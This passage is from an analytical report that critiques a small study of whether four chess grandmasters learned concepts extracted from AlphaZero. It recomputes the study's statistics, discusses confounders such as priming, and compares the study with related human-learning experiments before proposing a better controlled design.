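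The player would then write down how she had decided, and a second player would sort new pairs using only her description. If both players did well, the concept would have a usable description, whether in old words or new ones. If she did well but the second player did no better than chance, she would have recognised something she couldn't yet put into words. If most players failed despite seeing plenty of examples, the vector might be meaningless to people, even if a network could learn from it well.

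## Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

A player can learn a concept without being able to put it into words, so Schut and colleagues measured learning by puzzle scores. They gave four grandmasters puzzles to solve, let them study AlphaZero's solutions, and then gave them new puzzles on the same concepts. The four were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won world titles in some form of chess, though Gukesh won his after taking part. All four scored higher on the new puzzles. But the study was small and had no control group, so they may have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

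### How the study worked

Each player received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round of testing. No two players had the same concept, because the researchers wanted to try as many as they could. They tried 13 in total.

In Phase 1, the players had two hours for 12 or 16 puzzles, about eight to ten minutes each. They worked at home, chose a move or ranked several, and wrote down their thoughts. In Phase 2, they had one hour to study AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles. AlphaZero had run up to 10,000 simulations on each position, and the researchers showed them the line it visited most, with the main alternatives to the early moves. In Phase 3, they had two hours for puzzles they hadn't seen. The researchers had randomly divided each concept's puzzles between Phases 1 and 3.

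Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move. According to their preprint, they also marked an answer wrong if the move was right but the player's notes contained incorrect reasoning. The score therefore measures agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as good chess. For example, in the drawn position where AlphaZero forced the draw at once, a player would lose the mark for choosing a different drawing move that gave the opponent more chances to go wrong.

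The marking may also understate what the players learned. In Phase 3 they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking, and suggest that the players fell back on familiar strategies even though they had learned the concept. This is plausible, but the preprint doesn't report how often it happened in Phase 1 or Phase 3. If it happened just as often in Phase 1, it would not be a sign of learning.

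### The scores

Schut and colleagues published the results without linking them to names. The totals in the last row are this report's own arithmetic.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 |
| Total | 13/52 (25%) | 24/51 (47%) |

The journal article gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points. That fits 7 out of 16, which the preprint's percentages also imply. An improvement to 7 out of 15 would be 9 points, but nothing important depends on this one puzzle.

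Nearly half of the total gain comes from the first player. The other players' combined score rose from 13 out of 40 (33 per cent) to 19 out of 39 (49 per cent). This is still a substantial improvement, although they missed about half of the puzzles even after the lesson.

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe the gain as statistically significant. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary by chance if they repeated the study with other concepts. The average is easy to confirm, because the players solved 11 more puzzles across the 13 concepts, but the standard error is harder to reproduce.

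We can work out the smallest value that fits the published counts. The changes must add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative. They vary least if five concepts improve by two puzzles, three improve by one, and two fall by one. The standard deviation of these changes is 1.14, so the usual formula gives

standard error = 1.14/√13 ≈ 0.32

Any other set of changes that fits the counts gives a figure at least as large. The article's main text doesn't explain how the researchers calculated 0.12, so they may have used a different method. Until the method is clear, 0.32 is a safer lower limit.

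With a standard error of 0.32, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level (p is about 0.02), but a larger standard error would weaken it. A sign test, which counts only how many concepts went up or down, gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Both calculations treat the results for the 13 concepts as independent, but they come from only four people, and a player who had a good day in Phase 3 would score higher on several concepts.

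The evidence that scores rose is therefore reasonable but not strong. Even a tiny p-value would show only that they rose, and not why.

### Two successes and a failure

The preprint by Schut and colleagues describes some of the answers in detail. One player studied the concept behind the provoked pawn on h6 and the advance of the b-pawn in front of White's king. The player solved none of its four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3. In one of the solved puzzles, White moves a bishop to b3 to tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn before playing on the other side of the board. In the other, Black moves a bishop to c6, which discourages White from advancing the f-pawn.

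Both solutions are quiet moves that improve a piece and hinder the opponent. The solutions to the study puzzles for this concept fit that description, but so do many other good chess moves, so a grandmaster might well have found these two without studying those puzzles.

Players also gave two more correct answers in Phase 3 than in Phase 1 for a second concept, about controlling the centre with unusual piece manoeuvres. In one of its puzzles, White moves an already developed knight to f4 while other pieces are still undeveloped. The player found this move but missed a later part of AlphaZero's plan, in which a knight retreats to its starting square on g1. The answer still counted as correct, so a player could be marked correct after finding only part of the idea.

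The clearest failure involved playing for space and activity while behind in material. In Phase 1, the grandmaster correctly pushed a pawn in front of White's king but missed some finer points of AlphaZero's follow-up. In Phase 3, AlphaZero pushed the a-pawn two squares. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply by moving a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero treated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn to weaken Black's structure.

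Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster did not learn this concept, which may be inherently difficult or need more examples. They also think AlphaZero gives more priority to space and activity than people do. The grandmaster's notes suggest a narrower problem, because the player saw the right move and the critical reply but judged the resulting position differently. Four examples may be enough to show someone that a type of move exists, but not to correct their judgement of when it works.

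### Other reasons for the scores to rise

The most obvious alternative explanation is priming. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a player knows that the natural move is often wrong in these puzzles and may look harder for a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the journal article. They say top players are arguably less susceptible to priming than weaker players because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas, but that the size of the effect is unclear.

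The reply is somewhat persuasive, since a world champion already knows that surprising moves exist. But the grandmasters were already in the habit of searching for non-obvious ideas in Phase 1, and they gave only 13 correct answers out of 52. A player has to decide how long to spend on an odd-looking move before dismissing it, and seeing a dozen such moves succeed could easily change that decision.

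The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style. AlphaZero readily switches play from one side of the board to the other and gives material less weight than people do. That would count as learning, and might help them in games, but they could have learned the style from any good collection of AlphaZero's positions. Some may have known it already. Kramnik, for example, had analysed AlphaZero's games for the earlier probing study.

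The players were more likely to learn something general than a particular concept, because the researchers never told them which puzzles belonged together. A player with three concepts saw 12 puzzles, which can be divided into three groups of four in 5,775 ways. To learn a concept from its four examples, the player first had to notice, at least roughly, which four they were. A lesson that applied to all 12 required no grouping, so it was much easier to find.

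The test with grandmasters, unlike the test with neural students, had no control group that trained on random positions. The neural students improved on random positions as well as on the concept's positions. If people do the same, an unknown part of the grandmasters' 22-point rise was general improvement.

Uneven puzzle difficulty could also change players' scores, but only by chance. Suppose a player could solve three of a concept's eight puzzles without any teaching. A random split would put two or all three of them in Phase 3 half the time, so the player would appear to improve on half of such concepts and get worse on the other half. The result for any single concept is therefore almost meaningless. Over 13 concepts, however, the luck should roughly even out, and the significance tests already account for it. They don't account for priming or familiarity with AlphaZero's style, which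 would push every player's scores in the same direction.

### From the preprint to the journal

Schut and colleagues became more cautious between 2023 and 2025. In the preprint, they wrote that all the participants had improved "notably" and described the work as an important first milestone in advancing human knowledge. In the journal version, they added the discussion of priming and wrote that the result "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and that statistical conclusions need a larger study. On their Oxford research group's website, they call the work a "preliminary human study".

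The change isn't complete, because the journal abstract still presents the transfer of machine-unique knowledge to grandmasters as something the study has shown. The journal article also includes a claim of statistical significance that isn't in the preprint. Someone who read only the abstract would probably be more confident than someone who read the section on confounders.

### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

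Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard for this kind of result in 1988. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises his three levels of machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner communicates what it has learned so well that its users perform better than people who study only the training data.

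The last condition requires people to improve more after a lesson from a machine than they would by studying the examples themselves. Schut and colleagues correctly measured how well people do on unseen problems, but had no control group that studied without AlphaZero's analysis. AlphaZero also doesn't express its knowledge as rules, so strictly speaking it fails the condition for strong learning too. That matters less here, since a player who learned from examples without rules would still have learned.

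Stephen Muggleton, who wrote the rule-learning program CIGOL, later tested the criterion with colleagues. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), their 2018 experiment was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. Participants couldn't reliably work out a concept about relations between things from examples alone, but when they received a definition that a program had learned from the examples, they could apply it to new cases.

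Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game with the same logic as noughts and crosses but a different appearance. Players take turns to occupy cells, and win by holding three cells on one island or three with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning, which the researchers turned into words and pictures.

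The program used the idea of a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. This makes the rule for winning on the move after next short: make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Without the idea, a player can't just count pairs and has to check that every possible reply still allows a win.

Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window", meaning that it is short enough to learn and can be applied without keeping track of too many steps. People who received rules inside this window did significantly better than people who learned by themselves, while those who received rules outside it did significantly worse. This fits the compressibility argument and suggests that an overly complex explanation may be worse than none.

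AlphaZero's analysis might sometimes be too hard for a grandmaster to learn from, since players had only four or five minutes to absorb each puzzle's lines. Scores fell on two concepts, but this is not good evidence of the problem, because one unlucky puzzle could explain each drop. Still, a study that reports only an average gain could miss concepts on which the analysis made players worse.

People can also rate a lesson highly without learning from it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial in which people tried to learn a strategy for choosing what information to ask for next. One group taught themselves, another received explanations produced with a language model, and a third received concise explanations written by experts. People rated the machine-generated explanations higher in quality than the alternatives, but those who used them did no better than those who taught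 themselves. The experts' explanations helped only learners who had started with higher scores. The grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's ideas as "clever" and "very nice" is therefore weak evidence that they learned them.

### A larger experiment with a simpler idea

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with 1,155 people and a proper control. The task was not chess, and the researchers did not extract anything from a network's activations, so it isn't a replication. Participants chose ten moves through a network of links, gaining or losing points on each one. The best strategy, which people tend not to try, was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points. A simple learning program found it within minutes.

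The researchers randomly assigned people to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines. People in later generations could choose a player from the previous generation to learn from, and every network they had to solve was new.

In the populations without machines, only one person of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. In nine of them, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in the later generations of these mixed populations described the strategy in writing, compared with almost nobody in most of the others.

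The experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues is strong evidence that people can learn something from a machine that they would rarely have found themselves, and can pass it on. But the strategy they learned, accepting losses now for larger gains later, can be stated in a few words, and the researchers designed the task to reward it. AlphaZero's concepts are harder to learn, and a player can't see their advantage by comparing two scores. Brinkmann and colleagues cite the grandmaster study as a case in which players applied concepts extracted from a machine after seeing a few examples. To be convincing, that claim would need random assignment and a group with no access to the machine, both of which their own experiment had.

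### A decisive study

A better chess study could use each player as their own control. It would have two sets of three concepts, A and B. Half the players, chosen at random, would study prototypes from A, and the other half would study prototypes from B. Everyone would then solve new puzzles from both sets.

Priming and familiarity with AlphaZero's style should help a player about equally on both sets, while learning the concepts should help more on the set the player studied. If those who studied A scored 50 per cent on A and 40 on B, and those who studied B showed the reverse, the 10-point difference would be the effect of the concepts. It couldn't come from one set being easier, because half of the players would have studied each set.

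Detecting a 10-point difference would again take about 390 answers of each kind. Because every player would solve puzzles of both kinds, 33 players could provide these answers by solving 12 puzzles from each set, although a somewhat larger group would be safer. Several players would study each concept, rather than one as in the original study, so the researchers could also tell a difficult concept from a player who learns slowly.

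The two sets need to be quite different, or players who learn one might also learn the other. Neural students could help researchers choose them. Schut and colleagues found that students trained on one concept improved more on concepts linked to it in the team's graph than on unlinked ones, so researchers could look for sets with few links between them.

The test should also mix in control puzzles in which the natural move is best. A player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would start getting these wrong. The most useful controls would closely resemble a concept's prototypes, because a player who understands the concept should know when it doesn't apply. People who don't know what each player studied should mark the answers, and a second engine should check for other moves that are just as good.

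Testing whether the experiment meets Michie's criterion would require another group to study the same positions without AlphaZero's analysis. If this group did as well on the new puzzles as the grandmasters who saw the analysis, the positions would be useful training, but the analysis would have added nothing.

Finally, the players should take another test about a month later, with new puzzles. A temporary readiness to look for strange moves should have faded by then, while a concept a player has absorbed should still help. Some players could also teach what they had learned, as participants in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment did, to pupils who had never seen AlphaZero's analysis. If those pupils improved more on the taught concepts than on the untaught ones, that would suggest people can pass the knowledge on without the machine.
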